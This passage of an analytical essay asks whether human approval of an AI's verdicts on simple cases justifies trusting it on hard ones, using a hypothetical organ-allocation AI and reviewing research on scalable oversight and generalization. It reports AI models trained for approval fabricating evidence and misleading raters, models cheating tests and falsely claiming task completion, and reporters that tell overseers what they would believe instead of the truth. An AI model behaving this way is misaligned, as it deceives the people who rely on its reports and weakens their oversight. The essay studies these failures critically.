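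Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) describe a middle view in *Reflective Equilibrium*, on which a fully justified belief needs both some credibility of its own and a good fit with other beliefs. This seems right for the organ panel. Its members don't need a theory to be confident that twenty years of life are better than five, but their views about parents or smokers plainly need testing against their other beliefs. However, Rechnitzer and Schmidt's defence applies only to people who go through the process of adjustment. If the panel approves the AI's outputs and never revisits its own judgments, a bad judgment goes uncorrected, and the only safeguard is careful selection at the start.

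### How training compares

Brophy maps the parts of reflective equilibrium onto language model training. The text a model first learns from corresponds to people's unsorted moral reactions. Raters' preferences and hand-picked examples of good answers correspond to considered judgments, and the model's learned habits of response correspond to principles. The background theories include law, ethics and the "constitution", a written list of principles that some developers give their models. Repeated rounds of training correspond to mutual adjustment. Testers who try to provoke a model into behaving badly are looking for counterexamples, as philosophers do.

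Few of the ratings would pass even Rawls's relaxed filter, let alone the condition about looking carefully into the facts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only a minute on an answer.

The mapping also fails at the step Rechnitzer and Schmidt rely on, because developers rarely ask raters to revise their judgments in light of principles. Brophy finds a similar gap where developers use a constitution. The model criticizes and corrects its answers using the constitution's principles, but if those principles are fixed, a troubling answer can lead to a change in the model but not in the principles. Brophy also accepts that any real reflection has to come from the designers, who usually want acceptable behaviour more than justified moral beliefs.

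To add the missing step, an analyst might show the members of an organ panel that they had favoured parents of small children in most pairs, state the rule that seemed to explain this, and ask whether they stood by it. Some might withdraw their earlier choices, and the engineers could retrain the AI on the rest. Brophy suggests something similar for constitutions. People from different backgrounds would judge test cases, and if their judgments persistently conflicted with the constitution, it would be reviewed. Brophy calls the technical proposals for this preliminary.

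### When approval and correctness come apart

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when developers train models to win approval from people with little time. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Wen and colleagues trained small language models to win approval from automatic stand-ins for human raters, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students who could program had ten minutes for each program and could test it.

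Training barely improved the answers, but people's approval of them rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. People made more mistakes in judging the answers and accepted far more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the training signal | People's judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
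| Reading: predicted votes from a site where users compare chatbots | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

In one of the reading experiments, people's judgments were less accurate than chance. These people used the full three minutes for each question, and those judging programs spent slightly longer after the models were trained than before, so they weren't being careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

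Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The stand-in for the rater saw none of the passage, so the model could learn only to sound right. They repeated the training for one of the reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or the programming experiment, where the cuts were less severe. They accept that training for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how much this happens in ordinary training. Wen's team reply, in a version of the critique called *Do language models really learn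 to mislead humans via RLHF*, that such cuts are common and that real raters have no time to check long texts either.

The experiment's faults make it weaker evidence about simple cases but, in one respect, more relevant to hard ones. The repeat with full passages resembles a simple case, in which raters have what they need to tell right from wrong and training for approval can make a model more accurate. In the original experiment, as in a hard case, approval could hardly depend on whether the answer was right. One difference is that the AI that draws up the schedule may have all the information it needs, while the models in the experiment did not. But if engineers trained that AI on the panel's approval of whole schedules, they would still be rewarding it for schedules that look good to people who can't tell whether they are.

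People also judge less independently once they know the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them that a chatbot was right most of the time, but not always. On their own, participants got about 55% right. After talking to the chatbot they got 71%, slightly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answer every time. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate, did better on questions the chatbot had got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

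More effort made little difference. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw answers from the language model GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. The half who also had the model's suggestions about what to check got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even the wrong ones.

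Most participants knew little about these subjects, so the results don't show that people misjudge simple cases. They do show that the timing of the panel's judgment matters. If members choose between two patients before they see the AI's choice, a match is evidence that the AI judges as they do. If they see the AI's choice first and approve it, they may only be deferring to the AI's good reputation.

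### The errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* why errors that survive human review may be especially troublesome. They examine a plan to have AIs do much of the research on making AI safe, and focus on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists accepted that light waves travel through a medium called the aether, which doesn't exist.

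Training for approval removes the errors that people notice, but not the ones they miss. Suppose the organ AI makes 100 errors in every 1,000 verdicts, and the panel would notice 80 of them. Training on the panel's corrections removes 75 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The AI now makes 25 errors instead of 100, but the panel notices only five of them, so it will think the AI is almost perfect. If training also rewards verdicts for looking right, the number of hidden errors may grow.

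Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to differ from human ones. An AI designing a test of whether another AI is secretly pursuing its own goals might put the word "scheming" in the test's file name, where the other AI can read it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not look for it. Similarly, an organ AI might prioritize patients with longer medical notes, and no doctor on the panel would think to check for that. AIs may also produce arguments that no human can follow, or so much work that reviewers have to rush.

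Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The prediction that the surviving errors will become harder to catch rests mostly on theory, but it assumes only that reviewers have consistent blind spots and that training responds to what reviewers see.

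Human researchers have blind spots too, and physicists gave up the aether only after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fields where a mistake could do great harm before anyone discovers it. In ethics, where experiments give no feedback, people might never discover it. The argument also depends on people being able to approve a wrong verdict. They can't do that on questions of value if whatever people now endorse counts as correct.

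Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies for tasks of this kind: training AIs on easier tasks that resemble the hard ones, and splitting up the work of judging. Later sections cover both.

### Endorsing verdicts, reasons or methods

The panel could endorse the AI's verdicts, its reasons for them, or the method by which it reaches them.

Verdicts are the easiest to endorse independently, because panel members can make their own choices before they see the AI's. Rawls also wanted to collect verdicts, since a considered judgment in his sense states a preference without giving reasons. But agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about why it is right. For example, the panel may prefer a younger patient because of the years of life at stake, and the AI because younger patients cost less to treat. They would then disagree about a young patient who is expensive to treat.

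Approving a reason covers more cases than approving a single choice. If the panel agrees that fifteen extra years of life are a good reason to choose one patient over another, that judgment is relevant to thousands of other pairs. The panel can also object when the AI makes the right choice for a bad reason. However, in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, training made the models' arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Brophy warns that a model may also make up its explanation after the fact. Before relying on a reason, the panel should check that the AI acts on it, for example by changing the number of years and seeing whether the choice changes.

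People can approve a method of making schedules without being able to assess a schedule, and their approval of the method can extend to the schedule it produces. Similarly, they accept a criminal trial as fair without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. The organ panel might require the AI to consider only the factors on a public list, use weights the panel has set, and publish the results every year.

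Rechnitzer and Schmidt's account of filters suggests how the panel could justify such a method. They think people can justify a filter by applying reflective equilibrium to the filter itself and keeping it open to revision. The panel would likewise compare the method with its alternatives, the arguments for and against it, and the results it gives. Counting transplants would expose some bad results, as it did with the US lung score, but not a wrong balance between children and adults who have waited for years. On that balance, the panel could directly check only the method's choices between pairs of patients, so approving the method still leaves open whether success on simple cases is evidence of success on hard ones.

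## Why agreement on simple cases does not settle the hard ones

Step 2 of the argument is that the AI judges hard cases the same way it judges simple ones. Suppose the panel's members knew the facts, chose between patients before seeing the AI's choices, and found that the AI agreed with them in all 3,000 cases. They would know what the AI chose but not which rule it followed, because more than one rule would have led to the same choices.

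Rules that agree on simple cases but differ on hard ones may all be reasonable. Suppose one rule gives each kidney, when it arrives, to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. Another allocates kidneys to maximize the total years gained. With two patients and one kidney, the rules always agree. But suppose one kidney arrives today and another next month. A young patient would gain 20 years from either. An older patient would gain 15 years from today's kidney but will be too ill for a transplant by next month. The first rule gives today's kidney to the young patient, for a total gain of 20 years. The second gives it to the older patient and saves next month's for the young one, for a total of 35.

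The panel can assess this case, so it could add similar cases to the test. But when rules give different answers only in cases too complex for anyone to assess, the panel can't add cases that would distinguish between them.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman, who proposed the idea behind reflective equilibrium, also gave the best-known example of different rules that fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gem researcher who has examined many emeralds and found them all green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for a thing that is green and examined before a certain date, say January 1, 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald in the researcher's notebook is therefore grue as well as green. The notes fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for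 emeralds first examined on or after that date.

One objection is that "grue" is an artificial word, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language we start from. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is better "entrenched", meaning that we have used it in many more past predictions.

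The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out a similar example from arithmetic, taken from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant another operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person did fits both operations. If the sceptic is right, the person should answer 5 to keep using "plus" as before.

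Goodman's puzzle is about what the evidence supports, while Kripke's is about what makes one answer right. If the person replies that they were always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. Similarly, the organ panel's members are disposed to call some choices between two patients fair and others unfair, but they have no such disposition towards a schedule for 10,000 patients. If their dispositions alone fix what they mean by "fair", there may be no fact about which schedules are fair.

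Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", and many philosophers think that something other than dispositions settles what people mean. In arithmetic, at least, people have a procedure that they all agree applies to numbers of any size, but they have nothing comparable for fairness. Carlsmith's example of experiments on pigs showed that people who confidently use the same moral word in familiar cases may extend it differently to new ones.

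### An AI that predicts what people would say

Grue and quus are deliberately strange, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a rival rule that an AI might learn in ordinary training. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the fake.

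The developers therefore want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They add a "reporter", a part of the system that turns its internal calculations into answers, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters. A truthful reporter (their "direct translator") answers with what the AI knows. A human predictor (their "human simulator") works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond there?"

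| Scene | Truthful reporter | Human predictor | Answer people approve in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and people can see that it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The diamond is safe, but people mistakenly think it is gone | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | No | Yes | None, because people can't judge this scene |

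The truthful reporter and the human predictor get identical feedback wherever people are right. If people make mistakes in the training judgments, the human predictor does better because it copies them. Selecting the training judgments carefully removes that advantage but does not favour the truthful reporter.

An organ AI could differ from the panel's expectations in the same way. Asked whether the schedule will leave many patients in remote areas without a kidney, a truthful AI says yes if it expects that to happen, while an AI that predicts the panel's answer says no if the panel wouldn't notice. On purely moral questions, an AI that predicts what people now endorse gives the right answer if their endorsement makes a verdict correct. It may give the wrong one if the standard is an independent truth, or what people would endorse after ideal reflection.

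Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training. In one, the person who supplies the answers also operates the vault and tries to fool the other observers. This person knows about tricks that the observers miss, so a reporter that only predicts what the observers would say would lose points. But the training could then produce a reporter that predicts what a very careful person would say after checking for every trick people can think of. That reporter would still miss a theft that exploited physics nobody understands. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality so that it can later answer as if for an ideal one. This also depends on how the model continues a pattern beyond the cases in its training.

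None of this shows that training is likely to produce a human predictor. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, because they want one that works in the worst case. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones truthfully, since the AI has already worked out what is happening and reporting that may be the easiest way to answer.

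Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have the same reports, which don't include sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training depends only on feedback about an AI's behaviour, it can't guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest AI nearly every time, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine how the AI works inside.

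### What 3,000 agreed cases show

Without a guarantee, the panel might accept good odds, which 3,000 agreements seem to provide. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for such records. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 cases, that limit is 0.1%.

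The rule comes from calculating how likely the AI is to agree with the panel in every case. If it disagrees in a share p of cases, the chance that it agrees in all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%, and a higher p would make it even lower.

This is strong evidence about further choices between two patients, but even there a small rate of disagreement can add up. The schedule has nearly 50 million pairs, and 0.1% of them is nearly 50,000. Also, the calculation counts disagreements with the panel, which are the same as errors only if the panel is right.

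Agreement on the test cases is much weaker evidence about other cases, because the calculation assumes that test cases and future cases are drawn from the same population in the same way. Suppose 2% of future patients have a new kind of artificial kidney that none of the test patients had, and the AI gets half of their cases wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 1%, ten times the supposed limit, and more tests on patients without the device would not reveal the problem. The schedule differs even more from the test cases, since none of the 3,000 was a schedule or part of one.

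### A limit on errors in new cases

Statisticians have studied how much a good record on one kind of case can show about another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts the email of someone new. They prove a limit on errors that applies to yes-or-no questions. For the organ AI, the question might be "Should this patient get this kidney?" In the old cases, only one other patient is competing for it. In the new cases, the question comes up at some point in the ten-year schedule. Apart from a margin for sampling error, the result is:

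error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½ × divergence + λ

An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. For any two rules the AI could have learned, we can compare how often they disagree on the old cases with how often they disagree on the new ones. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. To get the last term, λ (lambda), we add each rule's error rate on the old cases to its error rate on the new ones and take the smallest total.

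Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.1% of old cases. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between old and new cases never disagree on old ones but disagree on 12% of new ones, so half the divergence is 12%. The best single rule is wrong in 1% of old cases and 2% of new ones, so λ, the sum of those rates, is 3%. The AI's error rate on new cases is then at most 0.1% + 12% + 3% = 15.1%, and it may be much lower.

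Now suppose that the right answers in a schedule depend on something that none of the available rules takes into account. The best single rule is right in every old case but wrong in 40% of new ones, so λ is now 40% and the upper limit rises to 52.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The AI must also be wrong in at least 39.9% of new cases, because its error rates on old and new cases can't add up to less than λ, the lowest total that any rule achieves. In both examples, the panel would see the same excellent record on choices between two patients.

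The engineers could estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers, because it depends only on how often rules disagree with one another. They can't estimate λ that way, because it includes an error rate on the new cases, which nobody can calculate without knowing some of the right answers. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) makes the same point about the corresponding term in a related bound. The new spam user can easily solve this problem by marking a few messages by hand, but nobody can do the same for a few decisions in the schedule.

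Ben-David and colleagues had in mind problems where λ is small, because people mostly agree about what counts as spam. The panel might think λ is small for organs too, reasoning that fairness is the same thing in a schedule as in a choice between two patients. That may be true, but it is an assumption about the hard cases that the simple cases can't confirm. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems for situations where the correct rule is the same in old and new cases. Even then, neither a small λ nor a small divergence is sufficient by itself, and a system can learn from old cases that closely resemble the new ones and still be wrong more than half the time.

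For a large neural network, the limit may be useless. Such a network can probably represent two rules that agree on every choice between two patients but disagree on every decision in a schedule. Half the divergence is then 100%, so the limit allows any error rate.

### Ordinary induction, natural concepts and simplicity

The mere possibility of a rival rule is a poor reason to reject the AI's verdicts. If grue is a reason to doubt the schedule, it also seems to be a reason to doubt that the next emerald will be green, and nobody seriously doubts that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman thought David Hume had shown that nobody can prove that any inference from past to future will hold, so it makes no sense to demand such a proof. Goodman wouldn't have asked the panel to prove that the AI's pattern will continue.

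But emeralds and schedules differ in how people discover their mistakes. In 2030 the gem researcher can check the prediction by looking at a new emerald. By checking countless predictions this way, people have learned which kinds of pattern tend to continue. They have no such record for hard ethical verdicts, because nobody has ever been able to check one by observation. The nearest substitute is to test AIs on difficult problems whose answers are known, as the experiments in the next section do.

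Goodman's idea of entrenchment doesn't help much either. "Fair" is a well-entrenched word, but people have mostly used it in cases they could assess. The categories a neural network forms in training may not match any word with a history of use.

Other philosophers reply that some concepts are natural, meaning that they group things that really are alike. This would explain why evidence about one case sometimes supports conclusions about others and sometimes doesn't. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to think all copper does, because we know what pieces of copper have in common that makes them conduct. We can't similarly infer that every man in a room is a third son because one of them is, since the men need have nothing relevant in common. The panel would have much better grounds for trusting the schedule than agreement alone if it knew why the AI's simple verdicts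 were right and the same reasons applied throughout the schedule.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give conditions under which simple cases would settle the hard ones. They assume that people judge an outcome by its features, such as years of life gained, and that its value is the sum of those features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose only two features matter, the years of life that patients gain and the years they have waited. A panel scores an outcome with 10 years gained and 2 years waited at 12, and one with 5 gained and 5 waited at 10. The only weights that fit both scores are 1 and 1. Anyone with a computer could then use those weights to score a schedule for 10,000 patients that no one could judge directly.

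Simple cases can determine the weights only if their features vary independently. If the second outcome had 20 years gained, 4 years waited and a score of 24, it would add no information, because weights of 1.2 and 0 would fit both outcomes as well as weights of 1 and 1. If a feature never varies in the simple cases, they provide no evidence about its weight. For example, every schedule affects how hospitals adapt to the rules, but a choice between two patients doesn't involve this adaptation, so we can't learn from such choices how much it should count.

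Lang and Forré also allow for mistakes by raters. In one early experiment, raters watching a video praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know what the raters believed, they can treat the praise as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can model people's beliefs exactly or even list all the features people care about. They suggest using the internal workings of large AI models as a substitute, but describe this proposal as preliminary.

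The most common reply is that we should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Addition is simpler than quus, and a training method that penalizes complexity might avoid rules like quus. Kripke rejected this reply because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for those hypotheses to be about. The engineers can set that doubt aside, since they only want the AI to learn a good rule.

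However, the good rule isn't always simpler than the bad one. Both kidney rules at the start of this section are simple. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that a truthful reporter might be simpler than a human predictor, because it only has to translate the AI's concepts into human ones, while a human predictor needs a model of how people think. But a more capable AI may have a larger and stranger picture of the world, which takes more work to translate. The model of human thinking stays the same size, so predicting people may eventually become the simpler task.

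### Telling values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, find a more basic limit to what simplicity can do. They ask whether an AI could learn what people value by watching what they do. People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their values and the way they turn those values into choices. They call the second a "planner", and it includes all of a person's biases. The AI has to work out both from behaviour alone.

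Suppose the panel often chooses patients from its own region. Its members may value local loyalty, or they may value impartiality and have a bias they would be sorry to discover. An AI that wants to respect their values should follow the pattern in the first case and correct it in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same behaviour also fits some absurd explanations:

- The panel is perfectly rational and values exactly what it does.
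- The panel is perfectly irrational and hates everything it does.
- The panel values nothing, and its choices have no connection with any values.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the three absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each absurd explanation can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so all three are among the simplest that fit. They also show that any sensible account of the panel's values and biases has a mirror image about as simple, in which every value is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given. An AI that accepted the mirror image would correctly predict every choice the panel made, but if it acted on the values it had inferred, it would produce the worst schedule it could.

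More simple cases wouldn't solve this. Grue and quus depend on a limited set of observations, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows how the person would act in every situation in their model. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a set of values, take little code, because someone could otherwise design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. The true explanation would have to specify each human bias in detail, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about mirror images doesn't depend on that conjecture.

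The result applies to an AI that has only behaviour and simplicity to work from. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is "no reason for despair", because a few further "normative assumptions", about what people value or what counts as a mistake, might be enough. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The organ panel could supply such assumptions by telling the engineers which of its choices it regards as mistakes. But the AI would have to interpret those statements too, as further behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

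## Testing the extension where answers are known

Nobody can mark the ten-year schedule, but researchers can imitate the panel's position using questions they can mark. They train a model under limits like the panel's, withhold the correct answers to the hard questions during training, then count how many the model gets right. Such tests can't rule out every rival rule that fits the simple cases, but they can show how often models trained with limited supervision do well on harder ones, which is the kind of track record people have for emeralds but not for schedules.

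In weak-to-strong experiments, the model learns from a less capable supervisor that makes mistakes, while in easy-to-hard experiments it learns from correct answers, but only to easy questions.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran a three-step experiment in which a small language model stood in for humans and a large one stood in for an AI more capable than humans.

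1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a set of questions. This model became the supervisor.
2. The supervisor answered new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model, the student, on those answers.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

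They then calculated how much of the distance between supervisor and ceiling the student had covered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 50%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover 0%, and one as good as the ceiling model would recover 100%.

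Students almost always outscored their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. The students came from the GPT-4 family, and the weakest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered over 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as they were, but almost nothing when it was very small. When predicting which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

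Weak supervision worked worst on the preference task, which involves predicting what people would approve. That task is also the closest to the organ panel's situation, because training on human feedback depends on such predictions.

Burns and colleagues improved some results by adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On the yes-or-no questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The non-profit research group EleutherAI later tried several methods, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of helping consistently. In the organ case, this term would encourage the AI to overrule the panel when the two disagree. That is a good idea if the AI's own inclination is usually right, which the engineers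 could check for pairs of patients but not for schedules.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outdo the supervisor it is learning to imitate because a large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, the stage at which it learns from huge quantities of text. The supervisor only has to indicate which of the student's existing skills to use. Similarly, if a child sorts leaves into maple and oak with a few mistakes, a botanist can see which distinction the child has in mind and then sort the leaves better than the child did.

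Later work supports this explanation. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different stages of pre-training. Students with little pre-training failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly once pre-training had gone far enough. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proved for small, simplified networks that a weak supervisor's answers can draw out a concept that pre-training has already prepared the student for.

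If this is right, the panel's approval could lead the AI to judge schedules well only if the AI had already learned something close to the right way of judging them. An AI that has read most of what people have written about fairness may have learned this. But it would have to have learned any consideration that no human has conceived of without anyone describing it.

### When the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

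In many of the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of the questions. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. On the yes-or-no questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required the correct answers, and without them the researchers could get only about a third of that improvement.

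Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This may be because a small model's mistakes have no pattern that a large model can easily learn. In some early tests with artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this precise for simple students, whose output is a linear function of the labels that train them. Such a student keeps the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and differ only in whether their largest error follows a pattern the student can reproduce. The student's own error is 6, worse than the supervisors', if it can reproduce the pattern, and 3, better than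 theirs, if it can't.

A less accurate supervisor may therefore be the better teacher. Suppose one organ panel makes mistakes in 10% of its choices, all of them random slips by tired members. Another makes mistakes in only 5%, but always by undervaluing disabled patients. An AI trained on the first panel's choices may well avoid its mistakes, because random slips give it little to learn. If it were trained on the second panel's choices, it would probably learn to undervalue disabled patients too, because those mistakes follow a simple rule.

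Even if the panel makes no mistakes, an AI can learn to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer without making it right (a spurious correlation). If the patients who stood to gain most in the training cases happened to come from large hospitals, the AI might learn to favour large hospitals and still match the panel on similar pairs.

Li and Cai prove that, in general, the engineers couldn't tell which panel is the better teacher by comparing the panels' answers, however many they compared. They construct two situations in which everything observable is the same, including both supervisors' answers to every question. In one situation, a student of the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor, while a student of the second does better than the second. In the other situation, both results are reversed. Knowing the correct answers to some of the questions, which may be only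 a few, can show which supervisor is the better teacher. The engineers could get those answers for pairs of patients through careful further deliberation, but they have none for schedules.

In several other results, a supervisor's consistent errors also limit what the student can achieve. In the theory that Yao and colleagues propose, the student improves at first, then stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias (its tendency to err in a particular direction). Awano and Suzuki prove a guarantee that also has a floor, which depends partly on the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor's confidence should match its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. This is a reason to record the panel members' confidence as well as their choices.

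More training cases don't always help. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student that was no more capable than its teacher and learned by the same statistical method. The student could outperform the teacher only if the number of examples from the teacher fell within a certain range. With too few examples it learned too little, and with too many it reproduced the teacher's errors. In their mathematical model, a student with greater capacity than its teacher sometimes escaped this limit. But they cite a large study of language models in which adding examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

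Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, a future AI will probably be very good at predicting people because it has read so much of their writing, whereas a large model may have learned little about how a small model goes wrong. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier when the supervisor is human, which increases the risk of a human predictor, a model that answers with what people would believe. Second, their student models' pre-training text contained many examples of people answering similar questions well, but no text contains examples of people judging ten-year schedules well.

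### From easy questions to hard ones

Weak-to-strong experiments use a supervisor that is often wrong. Step 1 of the argument is that the panel is right about simple cases, so easy-to-hard experiments are a closer test of step 2.

The early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school science questions, high school and college questions in science and mathematics, arithmetic problems and general-knowledge trivia. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade, experts' ratings of difficulty and the number of reasoning steps. They then tested a model on hard questions after showing it only easy ones, after showing it only hard ones, and after showing it none. Their measure resembles the one Burns and colleagues used, but the starting point is the model's own score without examples:

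supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

If a model gets 40% of hard questions right without examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, the easy examples have produced 90% of the improvement that the hard ones did (18 of 20 points). In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%, sometimes with as few as ten examples.

Training on easy examples even worked better than training on hard ones when people labelled the easy ones more accurately. For instance, a model learned more from easy questions with 10% of the answers wrong than from hard questions with 20% wrong. Similarly, an organ panel might do better by reliably judging many pairs of patients than by guessing about schedules.

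The benefit was smaller when the training questions were easier. Training on eighth-grade science questions (for children of about 13) recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, while training on third-grade questions (for children of about 8) recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues also warn that the pre-training data may have included some of the test questions, in which case the models may have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out.

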